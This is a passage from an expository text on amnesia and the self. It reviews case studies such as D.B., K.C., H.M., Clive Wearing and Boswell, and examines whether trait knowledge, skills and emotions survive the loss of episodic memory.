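W.J. might have produced these ratings by describing herself in high school, which she partly remembered. To check this, Klein and colleagues also had her rate her high-school self while she was amnesic. Those ratings correlated .53 with the ratings of her college self that she made after recovering, while the two sets of college ratings correlated .74. So she seems to have known something about what she was like at college without remembering any of her time there. The evidence is thin, however, because the difference between the two correlations was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in just the predicted direction.

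W.J. didn't consistently choose flattering words to describe herself. She accepted 19 undesirable traits, including "boring" and "undependable", and rejected eight desirable ones, including "polite". This matters because patients who simply chose flattering words would also give stable answers similar to those of a fond relative.

D.B.'s amnesia covered his whole life. He could not recall a genuine event for any of 24 cue words, and his family judged the six answers he gave to be jumbled fragments of his distant past. Yet he agreed with his daughter about his personality as well as two healthy people of his age agreed with their children. To check for flattery, Klein and colleagues compared his self-ratings with the ratings those two people's children gave their own parents. The correlation was .30, compared with .64 between his self-ratings and his daughter's ratings of him. Flattering answers,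 or traits that most older people share, might explain part of the agreement but probably not all of it.

D.B. had also lost many facts. He answered 42 percent of questions about his own life correctly, while the healthy pair answered 92 percent, and he said that British explorers had discovered America around 1812. His ratings of his daughter's personality correlated at .23 with her own, compared with .61 for the healthy parents. The healthy parents judged their children about as accurately as their children judged them, so the difficulty of rating other people can't fully explain D.B.'s low correlation.

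D.B. found most memory tests so upsetting that the researchers sometimes had to stop to let him recover. But he seemed to enjoy rating his traits and volunteered remarks such as "I always try to be considerate to others". He never mentioned a particular occasion when he had been considerate.

Klein and colleagues think trait self-knowledge may be separate from both episodic and semantic memory, or may belong to a specialised part of semantic memory that D.B.'s illness spared. Klein and Gangi's later review, *The multiplicity of self*, also concludes that trait summaries can stay largely intact when recollection fails. However, D.B. was compared with only two healthy people, and he may have had another way of answering questions about himself.

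### How K.C. kept his self-description up to date

In 1993 Tulving published K.C.'s ratings of his own traits. K.C. gave the same answer on two occasions for 78 percent of the words, and his ratings matched his mother's ratings of him on 73 percent. Some agreement is expected by chance. If two people each ticked 70 percent of the words at random, they would both tick 49 percent and both leave out 9 percent, so they would agree on 58 percent. K.C. and his mother agreed more often than that, but only by 15 percentage points.

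More importantly, K.C.'s ratings of his personality fitted the quiet man he had become after his motorcycle accident, not the man he had been before it, according to Klein and colleagues.

K.C. must have learned what he was now like without recalling past events, because he remembered none from before or after the accident. His old description of himself no longer fitted, so he could not simply have kept it. Klein and colleagues suggest that the mind can update a trait summary while a person is acting, before the event has faded. If a friend invites K.C. to a bar and he would rather stay at home, that preference can slightly change his view of himself, even though he forgets the invitation by the next day.

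If this account is right, a person doesn't need episodic memory to have accurate self-knowledge, or even to keep it current. K.C. lived with his parents and may also have learned about himself from them. But then he must have retained what they told him without remembering the conversations, so that knowledge wouldn't have depended on episodic memory either.

The case of R.J., a 21-year-old man with autism, provides evidence about how trait summaries form. His memory for events was about as poor as that of people with amnesia from brain damage, and it had probably never developed normally, but he knew his own personality about as well as other young men did. He did much worse on questions such as whether a lemon is sour, where his answers correlated at only .18 to .33 with those of healthy people, who agreed with one another at about .8. He gave stable answers about his relatives' personalities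 but described them as much alike. Klein and colleagues infer that people may learn about themselves by a different route than they learn about others. Because R.J. had some memory for events, his case doesn't prove that a person could build a self-description with none.

The review article *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* offers a rival explanation, in which people with amnesia judge their traits by introspection rather than from stored descriptions of themselves. In a simple version, a man who wants to know whether he is impatient imagines waiting in a slow queue and notices how he reacts. This would explain why D.B. knew himself better than he knew his daughter, since he could consult his own reactions but not hers. It would also explain why K.C.'s answers were up to date, because he would have worked them out each time.

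But introspection doesn't explain everything. W.J. described her high-school self and her college self somewhat differently on the same day, and she could hardly have inferred the difference from her reactions that day. She must have had some stored knowledge of at least one of those selves. It is even harder to explain by introspection how another woman consistently described a personality she no longer had.

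### K.R., who described her former self

Klein, Cosmides and Costabile (2003), in *Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer's Dementia*, asked K.R., a 76-year-old woman with severe Alzheimer's disease, to rate her own traits twice, two weeks apart. She could not name a pencil or put the numbers on a clock face, and she scored 9 out of 30 on a standard test for dementia. Her ratings were very stable, but they hardly matched her daughter's view of her and didn't match her caregiver's at all (r = −.11).

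K.R.'s family said the illness had changed her personality dramatically, so the researchers asked her daughter to rate her again, this time as she had been before the disease. The correlation between the daughter's ratings and K.R.'s own rose from .31 to .59. The son-in-law's ratings of K.R. before the disease correlated .79 with her own. K.R. was apparently giving a fairly accurate description of herself as she had been several years earlier.

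She had the same problem with other people. She knew her daughter's personality well (r = .65), but not that of her caregiver, whom she had met after becoming ill. Although she had known him for two and a half years, her ratings of him were unstable and correlated at only .18 with his ratings of himself. Two healthy women of about her age in the same home had known him about as long, and their ratings correlated with his at .73 and .68.

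The daughter and son-in-law rated K.R. from memory, and families may remember a sick mother as nicer than she was. If K.R. also chose flattering words for herself, the two sets of ratings would agree even if she did not know her own traits. Klein's team did not report comparing K.R.'s answers with ratings of unrelated people, a check they had used with D.B. But if K.R. had simply chosen flattering words, she could have done the same for her caregiver, and her ratings of him should have been more stable than they were.

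K.R. and K.C. both had very poor memory for recent events, but only K.C. had updated his self-description to match his changed personality. Losing episodic memory therefore doesn't by itself prevent someone from updating what they know about themselves. K.R. had Alzheimer's disease, which damages many other abilities, and Klein and colleagues suggest that it had impaired whatever normally revises trait summaries.

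*Sense of identity in advanced Alzheimer's dementia* (2013) compared 16 people with Alzheimer's disease with 16 healthy people living in the same institution. The patients' sense of identity was broadly intact, and their answers were consistent over two weeks. Some differences from the healthy group suggested that the patients, too, might be unable to update their self-knowledge. The study attributes this to poor episodic memory, but K.C.'s case makes that explanation doubtful.

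Out-of-date self-knowledge can cause trouble at home. A woman who still thinks of herself as patient but now shouts at her husband every morning may sincerely deny it when he complains. He may think she is lying, when she is describing herself as she was when they married.

### Roles and life facts

Many people would describe themselves first by a role, such as mother or teacher, rather than by a trait. Rathbone, Moulin and Conway (2009), in *Autobiographical memory and amnesia*, studied knowledge of such roles in P.J.M., a 38-year-old academic who had injured her brain in a bicycle accident three years earlier. She could not remember the 18 months or so before the accident, which included the birth of her second child and a move to a new house.

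Rathbone and colleagues asked her to complete four sentences beginning "I am". She wrote that she was a mum, active, academic and the survivor of an accident. They then asked for eight memories related to each statement, and for her age when it became part of who she was. She gave only 15 of the 32 memories requested, and most were facts or habits rather than particular events. She noticed this herself, and wrote that she had "*facts* I can tell you, not 'memories'". For example, she knew that she had met her husband through a caving club and that he was on her first caving trip, but she could not describe anything that happened on the trip.

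Her facts nevertheless clustered in time as healthy women's memories did, with most coming from within five years of when the matching part of her identity emerged. For "mum" and "survivor" this proves little, because she had become both so recently that the memories had little time to spread over. But she had thought of herself as active and academic since her mid-twenties, and the memories related to those identities were clustered too.

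P.J.M. said "oh yes" when asked whether she felt like the same person as before the accident. She went back to work and ran the London Marathon. Her case suggests that a woman can be sure she is her child's mother without remembering the birth. It doesn't show that a woman could be sure of this without any episodic memory, since P.J.M. could still recall some events from other parts of her life.

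In 2015, Matthew Grilli and Mieke Verfaellie used a similar task with people whose amnesia came from damage to the medial temporal lobes. Both these patients and healthy people supported their "I am" statements mainly with facts about themselves, so reliance on facts is not just a way of coping with amnesia. The patients could say what they were like, but they gave fewer supporting facts than healthy people did, especially for traits. A trait questionnaire would not show this difference, because people don't have to justify their answers on it.

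Knowledge of roles can also fail to update, as K.R.'s knowledge of her traits did. Rathbone and colleagues describe P.S., who became amnesic after a stroke and believed he was on shore leave from the wartime navy, which he had left at least 43 years before. In an earlier study by Donna Rose Addis and Lynette Tippett, people with Alzheimer's disease gave fewer and vaguer statements about who they were than healthy people did. K.R.'s clear picture of her old personality may not be typical of the disease, or it may be easier to judge whether "stubborn" describes oneself than to think of the word.

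### When facts go and events remain

People with amnesia can show that trait judgements don't require episodic memory, but as Klein and colleagues point out, this doesn't prove the judgements rely on semantic memory. Proving that requires people with the opposite loss, who remember events but can no longer say what they themselves are like. In 1996 Klein and colleagues called this pattern an untested prediction of their theory, and in 2003 Klein and colleagues knew of no patient who had lost trait self-knowledge while keeping the other components of the self.

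Semantic dementia is the most obvious source of evidence. The disease usually begins with shrinkage at the front of the temporal lobes. People gradually lose the meanings of words, and then knowledge of the things those words refer to. A patient may ask what a lemon is but still remember who came to lunch on Sunday.

A trait questionnaire is a poor test for him, however. If he no longer understands "stubborn", he can't say whether it describes him, even if he knows that he hates to give way. A wrong answer therefore wouldn't show that he had lost knowledge of himself. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by describing situations in simple words and asking what he would do, or by showing him films of people behaving in different ways and asking which person he resembles.

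Facts that matter to the patient may also last longer than others. Rathbone and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Julie Snowden and others in which people with semantic dementia knew more about celebrities who were personally significant to them than about other celebrities. Anyone relying on general vocabulary tests may therefore overestimate how much these patients have forgotten about their own lives.

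In 2012 Muireann Irish and colleagues reported that people with semantic dementia could describe recent events about as well as healthy people could, but did badly when they had to imagine future ones. This makes sense, because picturing next summer's holiday requires knowing what people do at a beach. K.C.'s difficulty imagining the future therefore doesn't show that this ability depends on episodic memory alone. Someone who loses factual knowledge may lose much of their sense of where their life is going, even if they still remember their recent past.

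### Does knowing one's traits make one feel continuous?

Klein has used D.B.'s case to argue that someone who remembers no events can still feel that he has continued to exist. Because D.B. retained knowledge of his own traits best, this knowledge might seem to be the basis of that feeling. A man who knows that he is considerate and always has been would seem to know that he has existed for a while.

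Klein's own reports make it hard to accept that accurate trait knowledge is enough for a person to feel continuous through time. In 2002, Klein and colleagues listed knowledge of one's traits and the experience of continuity through time as separate components of the self, and noted that severe amnesia can disrupt that experience. D.B. could rate his traits normally, but Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that testing showed he "was unaware that he had a past". The objection assumes that this description of D.B. is accurate.

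Other evidence suggests that he had some awareness of it. Klein (2012), in *The Self and Its Brain*, says that D.B. often broke down in tears because he couldn't recall his past. When he couldn't answer a question about it, he said, "I don't know, but I should, shouldn't I?" If he thought he should know about his earlier life, he presumably believed that he had one. He may have realized this only when questioned and then forgotten it, since his distress passed as soon as his attention shifted.

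Klein takes D.B.'s distress to show that he was still a single conscious subject. That is plausible, but a person can be a conscious subject now without feeling that he existed yesterday. In the same paper, Klein writes that episodic memory contributes heavily to the experience of continuity and that semantic memory also contributes.

Trait knowledge seems the wrong kind of semantic memory to provide most of a person's sense of continuity over time, because it isn't tied to any date. "I am stubborn" could be equally true of someone who came into existence that morning. Trait knowledge can also be out of date, as K.R.'s case shows. She had stopped revising her picture of herself, so if it made her feel that she hadn't changed, the feeling was wrong.

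Facts about one's life are more promising, because they have a chronological order. P.J.M. knew that she had joined the caving club, then married, then had children, and she felt she was still the same person. The three amnesic men Davis interviewed had also kept much of their knowledge of their own lives, and their sense of persisting through time was close to normal. D.B. had lost more than half of such knowledge. He knew the name of his high school but not his birth year or the name of any childhood friend.

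## Skills and habits that survive, and whether they carry a self

D.B. could say that he was considerate without recalling anything considerate he had done. Skills are even further removed from remembered events, because people can have a skill without knowing it. Henry Molaison (H.M.), whose epilepsy surgery in 1953 left him amnesic, improved at a drawing task that seemed new to him each day.

### Practice without a memory of practising

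H.M.'s surgeon, William Scoville, had removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. H.M. had fewer seizures afterwards, but he forgot daily events almost as fast as they happened. The psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1962 that he could still learn to trace a line between the two outlines of a star while seeing the star, the pencil and his hand only in a mirror. This is awkward at first because the hand seems to move the wrong way. He made fewer errors with practice, both within each day and over the three days of training, although he never recalled having done the task before. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) found in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* that he still had the skill almost a year after a later round of training.

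In 1968 Suzanne Corkin compared H.M. with healthy volunteers, which Milner had not done. Her tasks included keeping a stylus on a target that moves round on a turntable. H.M. started out worse than the volunteers but improved from day to day. His slowness probably came from damage to the cerebellum, a side effect of his epilepsy drug, rather than from his amnesia. In 1994 Tranel, Damasio and colleagues reported that all 28 of their amnesic patients learned the turntable task normally.

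In an earlier experiment, Corkin asked H.M. to guide a stylus through a maze that he could feel but not see. He learned to move the stylus faster with practice, but he did not learn the route and kept making just as many wrong turns.

Amnesic patients can also learn skills that depend less on hand movements. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire had patients practise reading mirror-reversed words. They improved as quickly as healthy people and kept the skill for at least three months.

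In *The scope of preserved procedural memory in amnesia*, Cavaco, Anderson and colleagues (2004) chose tasks closer to real work. Ten amnesic patients and 25 healthy people wove fabric on a loom, traced shapes that moved across a screen, and steered a cursor with a joystick that worked backwards. They also poured water into narrow cylinders from 20 centimetres above and pressed five hidden buttons in a set order. At first the patients did worse than the healthy people on three of the tasks, but they improved on all five.

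Some of that improvement may not have lasted. A day later, the patients poured no better than on their first attempt, and after about three months they were not reliably faster with the joystick than at the start. The healthy people kept a reliable gain on both tasks. But with only ten patients, Cavaco and colleagues could easily have missed a small benefit. In *Long-Term Retention of Computer Learning by Patients with Memory Disorders*, Glisky and Schacter (1988) report that patients who learned to operate a computer retained what they had learned for up to nine months.

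Habits can form in severe amnesia too, but very slowly. In 2005 Peter Bayley, Jennifer Frascino and Squire showed two severely amnesic men eight pairs of objects, one pair at a time. One object in each pair was always the right choice. The men needed many weeks to learn what healthy people can learn within days. At the start of each session they could not describe the task or the objects, yet they eventually chose correctly most of the time. In *An evaluation of the concurrent discrimination task* (1999), Hood, Postle and Corkin found that H.M. and another severely amnesic patient failed to learn a similar task, so not everyone with severe amnesia learns this way, at least with the amount of practice H.M. and the other patient had.

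### The limits of this learning

Bayley's two men could use what they had learned only when the task stayed the same. BioEd Online's *Humans learn without explicit thought* reports that they could not pick out the correct objects when the researchers stopped presenting them in pairs. Mirror tracing is more flexible, since Gabrieli and colleagues found that their patients transferred the skill normally to a new pattern. The difference may lie in what the patients learned. Someone used to the way a mirror reverses movement can trace any shape, but a habit of reaching for the cup when it is next to the sponge doesn't help when the cup is among 15 other objects.

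Rickard and Grafman (1998), in *Losing Their Configural Mind*, found another limit with a task that works like rock, paper, scissors. The black square beats the white one, white beats striped, and striped beats black. A habit of preferring some squares to others can't solve this. Someone who prefers black to white and white to striped will always choose wrongly between striped and black, so she will be right two-thirds of the time, however long she practises.

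Four healthy people learned the task easily. None of four amnesic patients mastered it, although all four learned another task with three pairs in which the same square in each pair was always correct. One woman chose correctly on 71 percent of 1,008 trials and showed no sign of improving. Another patient's accuracy rose well above two-thirds, but she was the only one of the four who scored almost normally on memory tests without a delay.

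This matters for personality because good manners depend on the situation. A joke that pleases people at a party may hurt them at a funeral. A person with amnesia may keep such distinctions if he learned them before his injury, but he may struggle to learn new ones by habit alone.

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, argue that H.M. did not learn a skill but gained only "motor acuity", meaning smoother and more precise movement. They think a skilled person also knows what to do and how to begin, whereas H.M. needed instructions every time. They cite an experiment by Roy and Park (2010), *Dissociating the memory systems mediating complex tool knowledge and skills*, which trained a man with amnesia to use unfamiliar tools. According to Stanley and Krakauer, his improvement depended on fresh instructions each day.

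Their argument works better for skills learned after the injury than for older ones. K.C. could play chess without anyone explaining the rules to him. People with amnesia seem to keep the knowledge needed to use their old skills, which makes those skills better candidates for carrying a self than H.M.'s mirror drawing.

### Remembering the lesson but not learning the skill

If skills and conscious memory depend on different systems, some people should have the opposite problem from H.M., with trouble learning skills but intact conscious memory. The best candidates are people with Huntington's or Parkinson's disease, which damage the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help control movement and habit. In 1984 Maryann Martone and colleagues gave a mirror-reading task to people with Huntington's disease, who were slow to acquire the skill but recognized the words they had read. People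 with Korsakoff's syndrome learned the skill but had trouble recognizing the words.

Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Squire found a similar pattern in 1996. People guessed from sets of cards whether it would rain or shine. Each card was an imperfect guide, so remembering any one trial helped little. Over the first 50 trials, amnesic patients improved about as much as healthy people but remembered little about the task. People with Parkinson's disease remembered the task but did not improve, which completes the crossover that Shallice asked for.

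Later findings on Parkinson's disease are more mixed. *Neuropsychiatric and Cognitive Deficits in Parkinson's Disease and Their Modeling in Rodents* reports that patients don't get faster on sequence tasks the way healthy people do, but seem to keep some ability to learn cognitive skills. *Advanced Parkinson's disease effect on goal-directed and habitual processes* discusses an experiment in which people with mild Parkinson's had trouble with deliberate, goal-directed choices instead of the expected trouble with habits.

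Parkinson's disease nevertheless offers a rough test of whether people need procedural memory to feel that they have a past. People with Parkinson's may walk stiffly, write in a tiny hand and struggle to learn a new dance, but doctors don't list losing the sense of having a past among the symptoms. The test is rough because patients still have many of their old skills.

### Two musicians

Clive Wearing, a British conductor and expert on Renaissance music, caught herpes encephalitis, a viral brain infection, in 1985. He could remember almost nothing for more than a few moments. Over and over he wrote in his diary that he was awake for the first time, then crossed out his earlier claims to the same effect. He recognized his handwriting but insisted that he had not been conscious when he wrote those entries. Yet he could still sight-read, play the piano and conduct a choir. His wife, Deborah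 Wearing, writes in her 2005 memoir *Forever Today* that he seemed himself again while the music lasted and lost when it stopped.

Lonni Sue Johnson, the artist described in *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia*, had the same infection at 57. She had drawn covers for *The New Yorker*, played the viola in orchestras and, according to PsyPost, made more than 400 flights as an amateur pilot. The infection destroyed her right hippocampus and 96 percent of the left. She couldn't recall any event from her earlier life and seemed unsure whether she had ever been married, although her marriage had lasted ten years.

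Valtonen, Gregory and colleagues (2014), in *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage*, tested whether Johnson could learn new music. They used three viola pieces, composed for the experiment and closely matched for difficulty. She practised only two of them, for about an hour each, but played all three in the tests.

| | Correct notes before practice | Correct notes 14 days after practice |
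|---|---|---|
| Two practised pieces (average) | 30% | 70% |
| Unpractised piece | 26% | 43% |

Six string players who didn't know which pieces she had practised also rated the recordings. Practice clearly helped her intonation and tone, but its effect on her rhythm was not statistically significant. Johnson kept insisting that she was seeing the music for the first time, and she made the same joke about the title nearly every time somebody handed it to her.

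Johnson could also still put some of her knowledge about her skills into words. She could not name the composer of any of 61 famous classical extracts, but she remembered facts about how to paint, play music, fly and drive, according to Neuroscience News's *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory*. This supports Stanley and Krakauer's view that a skill includes knowledge of facts. It also means that procedural memory can't explain everything she kept.

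### The case for a self in the body

Squire has suggested that habit learning is the source of "our preferences, dispositions, skills and myriad ways of interacting with the world". Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher, goes further. His term "body memory" covers skills as well as how a person stands and gestures, finds her way around a familiar kitchen and responds to other people's faces. He thinks years of experience shape these habits, so a person's past is present in how she acts, whether or not she can recall it.

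Fuchs argues that people have a basic familiarity with themselves before they recall anything, that this familiarity comes from the living body and its habits, and that recollection builds on it. This goes further than saying that a woman who can still ride a bicycle must still be herself. If he is right, dementia can destroy a woman's memories of her life without destroying what made them feel like her own.

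Pia Kontos, a Canadian researcher, reached a similar view by observing people with Alzheimer's disease in a care home. In a 2004 article, she describes a woman at dinner who reached under her bib and pulled out her string of pearls so that it would show. Kontos sees selfhood in gestures like this one. She argues that they express a person's upbringing and social world and don't depend on thinking about who one is. She and Fuchs both reject the idea that dementia leaves a person without a self.

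Their account has some experimental support. In Gabrieli and colleagues' study, people with Alzheimer's disease learned mirror tracing and kept the skill for a day as well as healthy people did. But the woman's pearls may simply have been uncomfortable under the bib, and an observer who expects gestures to express a self will probably interpret them that way.

### Shared skills and a personal manner

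Thousands of people can play the viola, so that ability can't be what makes Johnson who she is. Defenders of body memory can reply that people do things in their own way. Suppose two sisters, Rosa and Ines, learned the piano from the same teacher. Their mother can tell from the next room which of them is playing, because Rosa always rushes the ends of phrases. She has done so since she was ten, when she wanted her lessons to be over.

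*Gestures make memories, but what kind?* gives a small example of how experience can shape someone's manner. Healthy people solved a puzzle either by lifting real discs from peg to peg or by sliding them across a screen with a mouse. When they explained the puzzle afterwards, those who had lifted the discs made higher, more arching gestures. People with Parkinson's disease did not show this difference, which suggests that procedural memory normally helps produce it.

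The reply combines two points about Rosa's playing, that it is distinctive and that it comes from her own lessons, but they support different conclusions. Distinctiveness alone can't make someone numerically the same person, since a good mimic could rush the same phrases without becoming Rosa. The history of her playing can connect her to the girl at the piano, but Ines's more ordinary playing has just as long a history. So on the psychological-continuity view, even a skill that millions share can help make someone the same individual, provided that it comes from her own earlier learning. On the bodily view, neither sister needs the skill to remain the same person.

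A distinctive manner matters more to the people around Johnson, because it is part of what her family recognizes and would miss. Researchers know little about whether it survives amnesia, because they mostly measure speed and errors. The musicians who rated Johnson judged whether she played well, not whether she sounded like herself. Researchers could test this by mixing recordings of her from before and after her illness with recordings of other violists, and asking her old quartet partners to pick her out.

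### Keeping a skill while character changes

K.C. could still play the piano after his accident made him a much quieter man, so skills can survive a large change in character. Fuchs could answer that K.C.'s way of joining in a party was also a bodily habit, one he lost while keeping others. That seems fair, but it weakens the argument, because body memory would then include much of what we ordinarily call character, and experiments with looms and joysticks can't show that character survives.

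Procedural memory can preserve part of a person's character. When H.M. walked across the MIT campus with Corkin, he would cup her elbow to guide her along the pavement. A polite gesture like this may be automatic, but it is also a way of treating someone. Procedural memory probably can't preserve all of a person's character, because being considerate also means noticing when the usual gesture is unwelcome.

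### Skill without a past

H.M. once said that "every day is alone in itself" (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968, *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*). His improving skill at mirror drawing did not connect those days for him. Milner later recalled that H.M. was surprised at how well he could do it, since he had expected it to be difficult. A healthy person in his place might have concluded that he must have practised, but that would be inferring the past from evidence, as K.C. did when he looked at his old inspection report.

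Wearing's case is even harder for Fuchs to explain. Wearing could still conduct, a very elaborate skill he had built up over decades, but he felt that he had only just woken up. While he was conducting, each bar led to the next, which may have given him a sense of continuing for as long as the piece lasted. He may also have kept a basic familiarity with himself, as Fuchs could argue, but he plainly lacked the felt continuity of someone who believes he was conscious this morning. His case shows that a highly personal skill isn't enough to prevent that loss, though it can't show what caused it, because his illness damaged more than his memory for events.

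Slow repetition can teach people with amnesia a little about themselves. H.M. was not upset by his aged reflection, and when asked what he thought of his appearance, he said, "I'm not a boy." He may have grown used to his ageing face by seeing it every day, but the surgeon had also removed most of his amygdala on both sides, which could explain his calm. He did not know his age or whether his hair was grey. He could, however, draw an accurate floor plan of a house he had moved into five years after the operation, whereas K.C. never learned the layout of the library where he worked. To draw the plan and give the address, H.M. had to know facts about his life, not only habitual routes through the house.

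Skills also affect what others can fairly expect of someone. If a nurse with amnesia still knows how to lift a patient safely, her employer can blame her for doing it carelessly today. But her skill won't help her explain why she dropped a patient last week, or even remember that she did.

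## Emotions and preferences that outlast the events behind them

People with amnesia can learn to draw while looking in a mirror without remembering any practice, and some can learn to avoid something without remembering why. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient he had pricked with a pin hidden between his fingers as they shook hands. According to *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, she was later reluctant to shake his hand but did not specifically remember the pinprick.

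This famous story is only an anecdote, because Claparède had one patient and nobody to compare her with. By his account, she also said when pressed that people sometimes hide pins in their hands, so she may have kept a fact as well as a feeling. Rapaport's *Organization and pathology of thought* (1951) includes the English translation, "Recognition and 'me-ness'". "Me-ness" was Claparède's word for the feeling that an experience is one's own. His patient thought of hidden pins without that feeling, much as R.B. recalled scenes from childhood without it.

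A forgotten event can leave behind a mood, a conditioned reaction or an attachment, and these are easy to confuse. Suppose a nurse, Elena, shouts at Martin, who has severe amnesia, and he forgets it within minutes. If he is still upset half an hour later, he is in a lingering mood, which may not be about Elena. If the squeak of her trolley makes his palms sweat the next day, he has a conditioned reaction, a bodily response to a signal that once came before something unpleasant. If he still goes to another nurse for help a month later because she has always been kind to him, he has formed a lasting attachment to a particular person.

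### Liking people for forgotten reasons

In the first part of *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?*, Johnson, Kim and Risse (1985) played unfamiliar melodies to people with Korsakoff's syndrome. Five minutes later, they played the melodies again, mixed with new ones. The patients had trouble recognizing the melodies they had heard, but having heard them before increased their liking for them as much as it did in healthy people.

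The same patients then saw photographs of two men and learned a made-up life story for each. In the examples given in *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions*, one man had saved somebody's life and the other abused his wife. About 20 days later the patients could recall almost nothing of either story, yet 78 percent preferred the good man, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Their ratings of the two men were less extreme than those of people without amnesia, so some of the impression had either faded or never formed.

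A man known as Boswell seemed to have preferences like these in daily life. An illness had destroyed the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides of his brain, along with much of the surrounding cortex, and he could not learn new faces or facts. Damasio calls him David in *The feeling of what happens* and describes his life in the care facility where he had spent most of the past 20 years. When he wanted a cigarette or a cup of coffee, he often went to certain people and never to certain others, although he couldn't recognize or name any of them.

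*The Covert Learning of Affective Valence* (Tranel and Damasio, 1993) tested this by having Boswell meet three people repeatedly over five days. The "good guy" was friendly and granted every request. The "bad guy" was brusque, refused every request and gave him an extremely boring memory test. The third person was neutral. Boswell then looked at sets of four photographs, each set including one of the three people, and said whom he would go to for help. He chose the good guy more than 80 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. He chose the neutral person no more often than chance and the bad guy almost never. When the researchers asked what he knew about the three faces, nothing came to mind.

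Familiarity alone had made Johnson's patients like a tune, but it can't explain Boswell's choices, because the researchers controlled how much time he spent with each person. His usual tastes can't explain them either. He normally enjoyed the company of young women, so the researchers chose a pleasant young woman to play the bad guy.

Choosing a helpful person's photograph is far from being attached to her. Boswell's habits in the care facility are closer to attachment, but nobody had controlled how the staff treated him. In a lecture for the Neuropsychoanalysis Association, the neuropsychologist Oliver Turnbull described another patient, S.L., who became amnesic after a stroke. At first S.L., who was 85, was polite to the researchers but unsure who they were, and kept asking questions. In later sessions S.L. greeted them warmly and asked far fewer questions, but still did not remember doing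 their tasks before. S.L. seemed to be forming a relationship with the researchers, but may have just grown used to them, as Johnson's patients did to the melodies.

Turnbull also describes J.L., a 38-year-old man with profound anterograde amnesia who had 72 sessions of psychotherapy. In the fifth session, J.L. insisted that a bridge in Dublin was too narrow for cars and jokingly offered his therapist a million euros to prove him wrong. About six weeks later, he said he had gone to look at the bridge and admitted, "Okay I'm wrong!" The argument clearly mattered to him. But he knew what it had been about, so either his amnesia was not complete, or he had been reminded, perhaps by a note.

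### Learning to fear a signal

Researchers can measure conditioned reactions more precisely than attachments. They show someone a signal, such as a coloured slide, and follow it with a loud horn. After several repetitions, most people sweat slightly when they see the slide and can say which slide comes before the horn. Bechara and colleagues (1995) tested three patients for both the sweat response and this knowledge (*Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge*).

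| Damage on both sides of the brain | Could say which signals came before the horn | Developed a bodily reaction to them |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala only | Yes | No |
| Hippocampus only | No | Yes |
| Amygdala and hippocampus | No | No |

The first two patients show the crossover that Shallice required, because each did better than the other on one kind of learning. In a group study that supports the amygdala's role, LaBar, LeDoux and colleagues (1995) found weaker conditioning in people who had lost part of one temporal lobe to surgery, although such operations remove more than the amygdala.

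The third patient makes Boswell's case puzzling, because Boswell had also lost both structures yet learned whom to prefer. One possible explanation is that learning to fear a signal and learning to like or dislike something are different processes. *Evaluative Conditioning with Facial Stimuli in Dementia Patients* discusses this idea, noting that two studies found impaired fear conditioning in dementia but that people with dementia might still acquire new likes and dislikes. The tests also differed in that Bechara's measured whether patients sweated when they saw a slide, while Boswell's required him to choose a face.

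Boswell may also have had something like a conditioned reaction. Damasio once saw him turn into a hallway where the bad guy was waiting. Boswell flinched and stopped for a moment, but when Damasio asked whether anything was the matter, he said everything was all right. This was a single observation by someone who knew which person was the bad guy, so it is much weaker evidence than the photographs.

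### Sadness after a forgotten film

*Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia* (Feinstein, Duff and Tranel, 2010) studied moods in five patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The patients watched about 20 minutes of sad film clips on one day and happy ones on another. Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event* mentions a funeral from *Steel Magnolias* among the sad clips and practical jokes among the happy ones. The patients rated their feelings before the films, immediately afterwards, after a memory test, and about half an hour after the films ended.

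Participants took a memory test five to ten minutes after the films. Healthy people recalled about 30 details from each clip, according to Medical Xpress' *Study* (2010). National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* reports that this was six to eight times as many as the patients recalled, so the patients recalled about four or five. One woman cried for several minutes during the sad clips and later could not recall any details, but she was still sad more than half an hour afterwards. In two patients the sadness did not fade at all during the experiment. Happiness also outlasted the patients' memory of the films, though not by as much.

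Feinstein suggests that sadness lasts longer when people don't know why they are sad, because they can't come to terms with it. Another patient said that with good feelings she didn't worry about the reason, but "when I'm feeling really sad, then I have to find out why". The psychologist Merel Kindt pointed out that the researchers could have tested this by telling some of the patients what had made them sad. There is also another possible explanation. McCormick and colleagues found that patients with hippocampal damage, and their close relatives, rated the patients as more emotional and socially anxious since their illness. Such patients might therefore stay sad longer even if they knew the reason.

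In 2014 Edmarie Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel repeated the experiment with 17 people who had Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people. Four of the patients could not recall any facts about the sad films. All four were still sad after the memory test, and three were still sad after 30 minutes, according to Neuroskeptic, in *The Memory Fades, The Emotion Remains*. Across all 34 people, those who remembered less tended to be sadder at the end, but the correlation was modest (−.37), with differences in memory accounting for about 14 percent of the differences in sadness. The correlation also combines patients with healthy people, so it could appear even if forgetting the films did not prolong sadness. Alzheimer's disease might weaken memory and separately make it harder to recover from sadness.

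In a 2021 experiment, people with Alzheimer's disease responded to most positive film clips much as healthy people did, but less strongly to negative ones.

A mood that lasts half an hour may not be a memory. A woman who has just been crying still has a tight throat and a fast pulse, which could keep her sad for a while without her brain storing anything about the film. These bodily effects are probably not enough by themselves, though, because Feinstein (2012), in *Examination of the limbic system's role in emotional experience*, concludes that people need the limbic system, a group of brain structures that includes the amygdala and hippocampus, to sustain an emotion once its cause is out of mind.

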